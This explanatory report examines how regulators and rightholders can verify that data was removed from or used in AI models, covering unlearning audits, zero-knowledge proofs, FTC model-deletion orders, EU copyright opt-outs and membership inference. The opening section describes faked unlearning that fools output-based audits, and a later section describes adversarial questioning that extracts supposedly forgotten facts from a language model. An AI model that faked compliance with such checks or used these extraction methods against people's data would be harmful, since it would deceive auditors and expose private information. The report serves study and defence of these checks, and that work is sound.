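A company could pass even a well-chosen behavioural test without unlearning the data, because it controls the answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built deceptive submissions that gave the outputs an auditor would expect after unlearning, although the network still processed the data internally as before. They tried these on three output-based checks, which measured accuracy, membership inference and changes in the model's predictions. The deception succeeded 97.0% of the time when the request covered a whole category of images, and 97.7% of the time when it covered selected images.

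Their own method looks at internal representations, the numbers that a network calculates on the way from an input to an answer. The auditor runs the original model and the supposedly unlearned one on the forgotten images and on comparable images that the company was allowed to keep. Four measurements compare the two models:

- which units in the network respond most strongly to an image
- how far its representation has moved
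- whether the same other images still have the most similar representations
- how closely the image still resembles known examples of its category

If the forgotten images have changed much more than the retained ones, the change probably comes from unlearning and not from general drift. To find out how large a gap could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" and recalculates the gap. The model passes only if the second-largest of the four effects exceeds the resulting threshold, so one odd measurement is not enough to pass it.

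For removals of a whole category, this check accepted 98.9% of genuine removals and rejected 99.5% of faked ones. For removals of selected images, it accepted 94.9% of genuine removals and rejected 99.8% of faked ones. Access to the model's internals does not by itself explain this result, because an older check that uses the model's gradients (the adjustments that training would make) caught only 15.7% of the faked category removals.

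These results give a regulator only limited assurance. A company that had removed only three quarters of the selected images still passed the check 64.7% of the time, and 84.2% of the time for categories. An honest company can also fail, since the check rejected about 4% of models that had been fully retrained without the selected images. Those requests covered a tenth of the images at once, whereas the woman wants a single address removed.

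The auditor needs both models, the forgotten data and a system that reports the internal representations, but not the weights or the training log. Zhou and colleagues assume that this system reports truthfully, and do not check whether the company's customers get the same model. They tested only image classifiers, on two standard sets of small pictures and one of faces, and leave models that generate text or images to future work.

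### Questioning language models

Researchers often test unlearning in language models on invented people, because a model can't have learned about them elsewhere. The TOFU benchmark has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on all 4,000 answers, then tried to make it forget some of the fictional authors.

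One study compared six methods of making a model forget data about particular authors. Two leave the weights alone and steer the model through its input, and four change the weights. The main score, forget quality, measures how closely the model's behaviour on questions about those authors resembles that of a model trained without them, and 1 is the best score. The two steering methods fell almost to zero with 20 authors to forget. Three of the weight-changing methods scored between 0.92 and 1.00 in every test, and the fourth did less well, scoring 0.77 with two authors to forget.

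The team then gave the four weight-changing methods a harder test. A second language model wrote questions in eight styles about two authors the models were supposed to have forgotten, and revised the questions that failed to get an answer. Information leaked in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for the model without any unlearning. Methods with excellent benchmark scores had therefore removed little of what a persistent questioner could get.

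The leakage figures are probably too high, though. Another model judged whether each answer revealed the forgotten information, and a human reviewer agreed with it in only seven of ten cases. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. Some answers are also easy to guess. In the study's leading example, a model with a forget quality of 0.999 correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The study doesn't report how often a model that had never seen these authors would "leak" under the same questioning, which would help separate leaks from guesses. It also tested the attack on only one small model, with 40 questions about two people.

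*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six methods on three language models and found that unlearned facts are often easy to recover and can resurface when a question requires several steps of reasoning. Many benchmarks can also miss facts that ordinary use exposes, because they check only a model's most probable answer. Chatbots usually choose at random among several likely continuations, so an address that never appears in such a test may appear when a user asks the same question twenty times.

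### A cryptographic proof of unlearning

If auditors can check only the procedure, the company needs a way to prove that it followed the procedure. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that combines zero-knowledge proofs with hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of data. In practice, nobody can find two different files with the same hash, so a company that has published a file's hash can't later pass off a different file as the original.

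1. The company and its users agree on an algorithm for training and one for unlearning.
2. The company trains the model. It publishes hashes of the model, of the list of training records and of a list of deleted records, which is still empty. It also publishes a proof that the agreed algorithm produced this model from these records.
3. When the woman asks for erasure, the company moves her record from the training list to the deleted list and runs the unlearning algorithm. It publishes new hashes and a proof that it carried out these steps correctly and that no record is on both lists.
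4. The company sends her a proof that her record is on the deleted list, from which it follows that the record is no longer on the training list.
5. Each later update needs a new proof that no deleted record has returned. The company can add to the deleted list but can't take anything off it.

Users see only hashes and proofs, so the company doesn't have to reveal its data or its model. But users have to keep checking later updates unless they trust an auditor to do it.

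Computing these proofs is very slow. Eisenhofer and colleagues began with linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models, on 100 records of ten numbers each. On a server with two processors, proving the initial training took about four and a half minutes. Proving that the model had been retrained without ten of the records took 4 minutes 58 seconds, and checking the proof took 1 minute 48 seconds. An approximate method, which reverses training on the deleted records instead of retraining, cut the proving time to 53 seconds.

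The largest model tested was a neural network with four hidden neurons and about 50 weights. Proving its training on 100 records took 24 minutes. The smallest Llama 3 model has about 160 million times as many weights and far more training data. Faster proofs of whole training runs would help, since the framework can use any suitable proof system. The company could use hardware attestation instead, but users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and such chips have had limited memory and have leaked information.

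Even a fast proof would show only that the company ran the agreed algorithm. If that algorithm is an approximate method that leaves facts recoverable, the model may still output the address even though the proof is valid. A company could also forge batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a later zero-knowledge system, adds defences against two published ways of doing this.

The proof also covers only one exact record from one user. The same address supplied by another user, or the same record with a different spelling, has a different hash and can stay on the training list.

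The proof also does not cover undisclosed copies. A company could follow every step on one server while keeping the old model and the deleted record on another. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat secure erasure as a separate problem. They also leave it to other methods to show that customers get answers from the updated model. Cryptographers have made some progress on showing this, but secure erasure may be harder because a copy on an unplugged disk does not affect any of these calculations.

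## Orders to delete a model

If a company cannot prove that it has removed unlawful data from a model, a regulator can order it to destroy the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has issued such orders since 2019. They cover every model the company built with the data, whether or not the model memorised any of it, so nobody has to determine what the weights contain. But somebody still has to establish which models those are and whether any copies remain, and so far the main evidence of both has been the company's own sworn statement.

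### Cambridge Analytica's certificates

The remedy came from a case in which signed statements had already failed. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect Facebook data on about 270,000 people who took it and tens of millions of their friends. He trained an algorithm to predict people's personalities from the pages they had "liked". He sold personality scores for about 30 million Americans, and later some of the underlying data, to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the SCL group.

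Facebook learned of the sale from a newspaper in December 2015. According to a complaint against Facebook by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2019), a Facebook employee then told Cambridge Analytica to delete the scores and Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica replied that it had deleted what it had received. In June 2016 Kogan certified that he had deleted his data too, but he also disclosed that he had given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and page likes, something both had denied in December. Cambridge Analytica certified its own deletion in April 2017, sixteen months after Facebook's first request.

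Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, signed a certificate declaring that the Facebook data had been "accounted for and permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quotes the certificate in a 2020 letter to Parliament. The quoted passage doesn't mention models, although the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) reports that Facebook had also asked for derivative data to be deleted.

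The certificates had some basis in fact. The ICO found that staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted what they found. Around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts that removed more data from linked databases, including one called "kogan_import", and from backups. So the company was still finding material more than a year after it had first told Facebook that the data was gone. Its employees were unsure how well the deletion had worked.

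Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica in March 2018. Grewal (2018) explained in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* that Facebook had received reports that some of the data still existed, despite certificates that it had been deleted. Facebook still had not audited the company's servers that October, and a spokesperson told Good Morning America that it hoped the ICO would now give it access. The ICO had just fined Facebook £500,000, partly for not doing enough to make sure that those holding the data deleted it, according to DataIQ's *ICO confirms maximum £500,000 fine for Facebook*.

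Investigators found copies of the data in several places. The ICO's July 2018 *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update* reports copies on systems outside the SCL group and says they potentially cast doubt on the deletion certificates. By November, employees had confirmed to the ICO that some "proprietary data models" derived from the Facebook data might have survived. The FTC's 2019 complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, alleged that individuals or other entities still possessed the data, models based on it, or both. None of these documents identifies a particular surviving model, so the evidence is stronger for surviving data than for surviving models.

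The ICO had far more access than a regulator normally gets. It reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 TB of data, much of it seized under warrant, but it could not always tell whether the data it found came from Kogan's app. Cambridge Analytica had merged his data into a larger database of voter and consumer records, then used machine learning to calculate further scores for everyone in the database. The ICO required the people and organisations it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies, a kind of evidence that had already proved unreliable for Facebook. It could directly confirm the destruction only of material it held itself.

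### From data to models

The FTC's November 2019 final order, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, gave the company ten days to destroy the data and any work product that originated even partly from it, including "algorithms or equations". The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it, and to swear to both the destruction and the list under penalty of perjury. Kogan and Nix agreed to similar deletion terms in settlements that the FTC announced that July. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy, so it had little to lose from the order, and it did not contest it.

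Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and developed face recognition technology that it sold to other organisations. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition by default for most users and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Two lawyers, Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), wrote that the settlement appeared to be the first to require the deletion of intellectual property developed with unlawfully obtained data. The Cambridge Analytica order came earlier, but Everalbum was the first AI company still in business to face this remedy.

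The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* calls what Everalbum had to destroy "Affected Work Product". The term covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from users of the Ever app, including photos of their faces. The company had until 5 August 2021, 90 days after the final order of 7 May, to destroy these models and confirm it in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

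The order treats models more strictly than face embeddings, the strings of numbers that represent individual faces. Everalbum could keep an embedding if the user gave express consent within the 90 days, but it had to delete the models even if users consented. This is presumably because each model draws on photos of many people, and the company cannot remove only the contribution of those who refuse.

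Everalbum changed its name to Paravision and filed a sworn compliance report in May 2022. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the FTC had agreed to publish it after a request from the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group. Paravision addresses deletion in one sentence, stating that it submitted its written statements on time and that they confirmed the deletion. It does not list any destroyed models or explain how it found them or who checked. Elsewhere in the report, it states that none of the technology it sells was trained on data from the Ever app.

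The FTC could have checked whether Paravision deleted the models. The order allows it to demand records within ten days, interview employees who agree to talk, and pose as a customer. The published report does not indicate that the FTC used any of these powers to check the models, and the order does not require an independent auditor. Paravision may well have deleted everything, but the public evidence for this is the company's own statement, made under threat of prosecution.

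### Children's data and shop cameras

In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled an FTC case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that WW had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms built with it. The settlement extended the deletion remedy to children's privacy law, under which the FTC can seek a fine for a first offence. It also put the remedy into a federal court order, so a company that disobeys risks being held in contempt.

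The order against Edmodo, an online classroom service, followed in May 2023. It covers models developed with children's information that Edmodo had collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation. This is fairer than a rule covering all children's data, but complying with it requires more detailed records. Edmodo would need to know which children's data had gone into each model and what permission it had for each child at the time. Without those records, the company must either destroy every model that might be affected or guess which ones the order covers.

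In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The third-party requirement matters because a shop usually buys such a system from a supplier, which might use the shop's images to improve its own products. The supplier is not a party to the order, so Rite Aid has limited means of making it comply.

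The Rite Aid order also requires regular independent assessments, but these cover the company's information security programme. The FTC was therefore willing to make a company pay for outside checks, and could presumably ask for one on the destruction of models too.

### What the company would have to find

Suppose a company trained a face recognition model on a million photos and obtained a tenth of them unlawfully. Under an order like Everalbum's, it would have to track down

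- every version of the model, including copies saved partway through training and abandoned experiments
- every model that engineers made by training one of those versions further, for example to suit an airport's cameras
- every model that learned from the original's outputs, such as a smaller one trained to imitate it
- backups, and copies on laptops or with cloud providers
- copies that customers and partners hold.

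For the first two groups, the company needs records that link each model to its training data and to the model it started from. A careful developer will have most of them. But the ICO found that Cambridge Analytica's staff had not always kept accurate records of what they did with personal data, so the company could hardly have produced a complete list even if it had wanted to.

Models trained on another model's outputs are harder to classify. Suppose the original model sorts a new, lawfully acquired set of photos by person, and the company trains a replacement on the result. The replacement has never processed an unlawful photo, but it was trained on sorting done by a model that had. The phrase "developed in whole or in part" could cover the replacement, though the company would surely dispute that. Haislmaier and Sudentas count derived models among the questions that the Everalbum settlement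 left open. The Cambridge Analytica order fits this case better because it covers any information that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data.

Copies of a model are a problem even if the records of its training are perfect. The smallest Llama 3 model fits on a cheap USB stick, and a face recognition model is usually much smaller. Customers may also run the software on their own machines. Everalbum's order binds the company, its staff and anyone acting in concert with them who knows about the order, which probably leaves out an ordinary customer. Paravision's phrase "the technology that Paravision sells" refers to its current products, and the report does not account for older versions that customers may have installed.

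An outsider who suspects that a current product is derived from a banned model could test whether it responds unusually to the unlawful photos, but the company has had to delete those photos. The Everalbum order exempts material that a government agency asks the company to keep, so the FTC could have a sample preserved for the test. This would mean keeping people's photos for longer to check whether the company still benefits from them.

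A hidden copy is most likely to be discovered because someone who worked with it talks. Press reports and a whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, exposed Cambridge Analytica's false assurances. Wylie had himself certified to Facebook that he had destroyed his copy of the data. A sworn statement helps because it gives an employee who knows it is false something definite to contradict, and it exposes the person who signed it to prosecution. The company also faces fines, which the FTC put at a maximum of $42,530 for each violation of an order in 2019. Each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation, so concealing a model for a year could cost about $15.5 million.

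### Whether destruction is worth the cost

The law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company that deletes unlawfully used data should be allowed to keep models that do not contain it. The main argument against allowing this is that the company would keep most of what it gained. A developer rarely needs the training photos once training is over, so an order to delete only the photos takes little from it. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse* reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order a "course correction" for this reason. Everalbum paid no fine, so the loss of its models was the main penalty.

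Deletion orders can also be justified as a deterrent. Suppose unlawful data is worth $10 million to a developer and regulators catch one offender in five. If offenders who are caught lose only the $10 million, breaking the law costs $2 million on average, so it is worth the risk. If they must replace a large language model, at the $46 million estimated earlier for a full training run, the average cost rises to $9.2 million. That nearly removes the incentive, and lost sales while the company retrains might remove the rest. The deterrent is weaker if the company can disobey the order and keep a copy with little risk of discovery.

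Companies consider deletion disproportionate. Orders that cover any model built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data set no lower limit, so one unlawful photo among a million is enough to require deletion. The penalty then depends on how expensive the model is rather than how serious the offence was. It can also ruin a small company whose only product is the model, while a large company can retrain and stay in business.

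A regulator could set a threshold, for instance by exempting models for which less than 1% of the training data was unlawful. But it would then have to verify the percentage, which would be a poor measure of what the data contributed, since a few thousand rare images may matter more than a million ordinary ones. Exempting models that no longer contain the data would be even harder, because companies cannot yet prove that they have removed it. The strict rule is crude, but to apply it a regulator only has to establish whether any of the data went into the model.

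An order to delete a model can also harm innocent customers. If an airport, a hospital and a software company have each built a product on the same model, an order covering every copy would penalise all three, though they may have known nothing about the data. If the order covers only the developer's copy, the customers can keep using the model, and the developer may already have been paid for it. A regulator could give customers time to switch to a replacement, which seems a sensible compromise, though the unlawful model would stay in use in the meantime. No order can recall weights that the developer has already published.

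### The turn in 2026

The FTC has recently become more reluctant to order deletion. On 30 March 2026 it released a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and Match Group Americas over users' photos that OkCupid gave in 2014 to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai used the photos to develop face recognition. The settlement requires no deletion of data and no payment (Hughes and Whitford 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*), although this looks like an obvious case for the Everalbum remedy. It forbids the two companies to misrepresent how they collect and use data and what their privacy controls do.

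Even an order to delete models would have had limited effect if it bound only the dating companies, because Clarifai had the models. The FTC would also have had to bring a case against Clarifai, or at least require OkCupid to pass on a demand for deletion, as in the Rite Aid order. Without either step, the settlement gives users no assurance about any model trained on their faces.

Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said on the same day that people regard deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford point out that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. Two settlements are not a formal change of policy, and a later commission could return to the remedy without a new law.

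A private settlement distinguished more explicitly between data and models. Authors had sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

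The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from those files, except where it has a legal duty to preserve evidence. Anthropic itself certifies the destruction. The settlement does not require it to delete or retrain any model, because the claims that remained after the ruling concerned how Anthropic had acquired and kept the books.

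Anthropic's promise to delete the book files is easier to check than Everalbum's. A book file has a title and recognisable text, so an inspector with access to the company's storage could search for it, and nobody has to decide whether a later model counts as a descendant. The inspector could still miss a copy on a disk that the company had not disclosed. Anthropic owes the authors $1.5 billion whether or not anyone can confirm that every file is gone.

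## Copyright opt-outs in the European Union

In the Anthropic case, the American judge treated training on books as fair use whether or not their authors agreed. Authors in the EU can opt out, and developers must have a policy for respecting their opt-outs. But an author who has opted out can't tell from the policy whether a developer trained on the work anyway.

### Reserving rights

Copying a protected work normally requires the rightholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose, even commercially, and keep the copy for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use of the work "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable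 means for material on the web.

A separate exception in Article 3 lets universities and other research organisations mine works for scientific research even if the rightholders have opted out.

The directive predates ChatGPT, and lawyers still dispute whether Article 4, which developers rely on, covers the training of generative models. Emmanuel Maurel, a member of the French National Assembly, sets out the argument against developers in a committee report (Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*). He notes that international copyright law allows exceptions only in special cases that leave the normal exploitation of a work intact, and that training on much of the internet may exceed those limits. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception applies to a chatbot trained on press articles, and Maurel expected a judgment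 in early 2027. If the Court decides that it does not apply, developers would generally need permission to train on protected works, and rightsholders would no longer need to opt out.

### A duty to have a policy

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the developer identifies and respects reservations under Article 4(3), including through state-of-the-art technology. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, turns this into more specific commitments. Developers can choose whether to sign it, and Meta and xAI have not signed its copyright chapter. Those that sign agree to

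- set out their policy in a single document and make named people or teams responsible for it
- respect paywalls and other technical barriers when they crawl the web, and exclude sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently on a commercial scale
- use crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid, and comply with other suitable machine-readable protocols
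- reduce the risk that their models produce infringing output
- give rightholders a contact point for complaints.

Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) describes the commitments on crawling in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code encourages, but does not require, signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy. According to Crowell's *Code of practice for general purpose AI models published*, signatories must check for themselves that the policy complies with each member state's copyright law.

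These duties concern conduct, so a regulator can check many of them by reading the policy, inspecting the crawler's code and asking who handles complaints. But a developer can keep every commitment and still train on an article whose publisher opted out, because the article can arrive by a route the commitments don't cover.

### One article's route into a model

A newspaper that publishes an investigation on its website might opt out through robots.txt. The line "User-agent: GPTBot" names the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data, and "Disallow: /" on the next line asks it to stay away from the whole site. The newspaper can easily prove that it opted out if it keeps dated copies of the file. But robots.txt is only a request and doesn't block crawlers. The newspaper must also either name each crawler or ask all of them, including those of search engines, to stay away.

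The newspaper can next check its server logs, which record when each visitor came, which pages it requested, its network address and the name it gave. If GPTBot read robots.txt and left, the opt-out worked on that visit. If it downloaded the investigation from an address that belongs to OpenAI, the newspaper has good evidence that OpenAI ignored the opt-out. The address matters because anyone can give a crawler the name GPTBot. A crawler that identifies itself as an ordinary browser looks much like a reader in the logs. Even a download from OpenAI's address doesn't prove training, because the crawler may have fetched the page for a search engine. Maurel reports that witnesses before the National Assembly complained that it is hard to tell what a crawler is for.

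If another website copies the investigation and doesn't opt out, a crawler can collect the copy without visiting the newspaper's server, so the newspaper's logs won't record it. The newspaper can argue that its reservation covers the article wherever it appears, since Article 4(3) lets it reserve the use of a work, even though its robots.txt file covers only its own website. But the crawler cannot detect that reservation from the other website. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes a study of one possible remedy, in which rightholders would enter their works in a registry and software would recognise copies from digital fingerprints of their content. The Commission is also trying to settle which opt-out protocols developers must recognise, a process it opened with the consultation described in SCL's *European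 Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

The copy may also end up in a dataset that someone else has put together. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on legislation, notes in an opinion published by the Sénat that training data can come from such collections. Hugging Face, for instance, built FineWeb from more than ten years of web crawls by the non-profit Common Crawl. The newspaper can search a public collection for evidence, but it may never learn that a private one exists. The code's commitments cover crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf, which arguably leaves out a collection that somebody made earlier for another purpose.

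The developer then removes duplicates, filters out poor-quality pages and samples what remains. Any of these steps may remove the newspaper's investigation. Only the developer's own records show whether it stayed in the training data, since the training data summary that the AI Act requires developers to publish does not list individual works. The newspaper can still query the finished model.

### Membership inference

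*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that a model's predictions can reveal which records it was trained on. The researchers trained a second program to distinguish the model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records. Their tests included models made with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

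For language models, such tests usually start from the loss, which measures how badly a model f predicts a text x of n tokens:

ℓ(f, x) = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. Training on a text tends to lower its loss. But a predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, has a low loss anyway, so the simplest test, which flags every text below a fixed loss, mostly finds predictable texts.

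Stronger tests compare the model with reference models. The tester trains many similar models, half with the newspaper's investigation in the data and half without it, and measures each model's loss on the investigation. Suppose the losses form two bell curves, centred on 2.10 for models trained on the investigation and 2.30 for the others, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the suspect model has a loss of 2.05, the first curve is about 20 times as high as the second at that point, so this result is about 20 times as likely for a model trained on the investigation as for one that was not.

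The tester must also decide how low a loss has to be to justify an accusation. With a threshold of 2.07, the tester has a 1% chance of accusing a developer that did not use the text (the false-positive rate) and a 37% chance of accusing one that did (the true-positive rate). Researchers often report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate because a test can be right most of the time and still produce too many false accusations to be useful in court.

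### False accusations

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but not if the test is applied to many works. Suppose a collecting society, which manages rights for thousands of authors, tests 100,000 works. The developer used 2,000 of them. With the bell curves from the example, the society would get these results:

| False-positive rate | Used works detected, of 2,000 | Unused works flagged, of 98,000 | Share of accusations that are false |
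|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 744 | 980 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 276 | 98 | 26% |
| 0.001% | 24 | 1 | 4% |

At 1%, most of the accusations are false. A stricter threshold nearly eliminates the false ones but misses almost 99% of the works the developer used. The results also depend on how many works the developer used, which is what the society is trying to find out. If the developer had used half of them, the test at 1% would make about 18,600 correct accusations and 500 false ones.

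Tests on real language models separate the two groups much less clearly than this example does. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran a very expensive version of the test, training reference models with up to a billion weights. In realistic conditions its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, was below 0.7. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test identified the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the losses again form bell curves, a test with an AUC of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 1% would detect about 113 of the 2,000 used works, and nine in ten accusations would be false. Hayes and colleagues also found that many individual verdicts were so unstable that they were no better than a coin toss. The leading commercial models are far larger than the ones they tested, and the size of their training data probably weakens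 the test further.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests also often flag items that merely resemble something in the training data. They imagine an auditor presenting such a result in court, where the accused company then shows how often the test fails on similar items. Many news articles closely resemble one another because newspapers rewrite the same agency reports.

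### The world without the article

Better tests might reduce these errors. But Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no test of this kind can prove that a commercial model was trained on a given text, because nobody can establish the test's false-positive rate. Let D₀ be the developer's training data without the investigation. The rate is then

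FPR = P(the test flags x, if f was trained on D₀).

To measure it, the newspaper would have to train many models on D₀ using the developer's training procedure and count how often the test flags the investigation. The newspaper knows neither the data nor the exact procedure, and it couldn't afford the computation even with both. The developer knows both, but if it gave the newspaper access to its training data, the newspaper could search for the investigation directly instead of using the test.

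Researchers have tried several substitutes. The easiest is to see how often the test flags articles published after the developer finished collecting data, since the model can't have trained on those. But newer articles mention new events and people, which alone may make them harder for the model to predict. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but it works only for articles from that short period. Stated cut-off dates can also be wrong, and the developer may have crawled the newspaper's site a year before the official date.

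Even perfectly matched articles would not be enough. Suppose half of all models trained without the investigation happen to have a loss of 0 on it, while every model has a loss of 1 on every other unused article. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the comparison articles, so its false-positive rate would appear to be zero, even though it would be 50% for the investigation.

The newspaper could instead compare how well the model predicts the published investigation and unpublished drafts. Much better predictions of the final version would not prove that the developer used the investigation itself, because other newspapers will have quoted it and the model could have trained on those quotations. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this problem with an imaginary case in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as well have called him Leo Osborne. A model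 that had never trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the internet and training the model again.

The argument is convincing about proof. An expert witness could not honestly tell a judge that the test would wrongly flag a developer only one time in a thousand. But a suspicious result may still be a good reason to demand the developer's records.

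### Planted strings and recited passages

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, because each allows someone to calculate or at least reasonably bound the false-positive rate.

A publisher can plant a random string, known as a canary, in an article before publishing it. For example, a newspaper could pick one string at random from a million candidates and hide it in the page's code. Later, it would measure the model's loss on every candidate and rank them from lowest to highest. If the developer did not train on the planted string, the probability that it ranks among the lowest k of N candidates is at most k/N. With a million candidates and a cutoff of the lowest 100, the false-positive rate is therefore at most one in 10,000. The newspaper can calculate this limit without retraining the model because it chose the string at random.

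This only works if the string doesn't influence anything else on the web, so it should be meaningless and invisible to readers. It must also remain in the data after the developer cleans it and have a measurable effect on the model. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues call such strings "copyright traps" and tested them by training a model with 1.3 billion weights. Traps of medium length went undetected even after 100 repetitions. Longer traps, repeated many more times, were detectable, with an AUC of 0.75. Developers routinely remove repeated text, which would weaken these traps. The newspaper would also need access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

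Watermarking spreads the random signal through the text itself. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher's software slightly favours green ones. If a model trained on the text produces far more green words than expected, the publisher can calculate how likely that is by chance. Zhang and colleagues report that this can work even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. Watermarking is better suited to text that a machine wrote or reworded than to an investigative article whose author chose each word. Neither method helps with articles that developers have already collected.

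The remaining method is extraction. If a short prompt makes the model recite a long and distinctive passage, the false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because there is only one obvious continuation, but the next two or three sentences of a news report could be written in an enormous number of ways. The Harry Potter novel that Cooper and colleagues extracted from Llama 3.1 70B is easily long and distinctive enough, and Maurel mentions American researchers who in early 2026 got several AI models to quote long extracts from protected books. However, models memorise few texts well enough for this method to work.

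If a model recites a passage from a newspaper article, the newspaper can't tell whether the developer took it from the newspaper's own website or from another site that had copied it. A canary, which is a unique string hidden in the page's code, doesn't help if the other site copied the code along with the text. The newspaper would know that its work was in the training data, but not whether the developer had ignored its robots.txt file.

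### Presuming that the developer used the work

Some legislators want to put more of the burden of proof on developers. A French bill introduced by Senator Laure Darcos would do this in civil copyright disputes. The version the Senate passed, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), would create a presumption that a developer had used a protected work if some indication "makes such use plausible" (translation by Music Business Worldwide). The indication could concern how the developer built or deployed the system, or what the system produces. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it did not use the work.

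Maurel, who reported on the bill for the Assembly's culture committee, gives examples of sufficient indications: proof that a developer used pirate libraries, memorised passages, or output that resembles a work or imitates its style. Imitation of style seems to be weak evidence, because a model can learn a good deal about a famous artist's style from other people's imitations, just as it can learn about Harry Potter without being trained on the books. If courts also accepted membership inference, the developer could have to prove that it had not used the work in each of the 980 false accusations in the example.

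The Conseil d'État found no conflict between the bill and the French constitution or EU law, because member states decide how parties prove their claims in court. It stressed that the bill presumes only that the content was used, and that a judge must still decide whether the use was unlawful. The newspaper would have little left to prove, because the presumption would settle the question of use, the hardest part of its case, and its opt-out would prevent the developer from relying on Article 4.

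Developers mainly object that the bill is impossible to comply with. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, argues that nobody can supply the negative proof the bill requires, and that the bill would lead to many more lawsuits and put French AI at a disadvantage. Maurel replies that companies in other industries are responsible for tracing their materials, and that the bill would encourage developers to document their sources and buy licences. He doubts that it would lead to so many lawsuits, because suing is expensive for authors.

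Both sides have a point. A developer with complete records can search them for the investigation, and can find reworded copies if its software is good enough. A start-up that has built its chatbot on Llama 3 is in a much worse position, because the bill covers providers of systems as well as models and the start-up has never seen Meta's training data.

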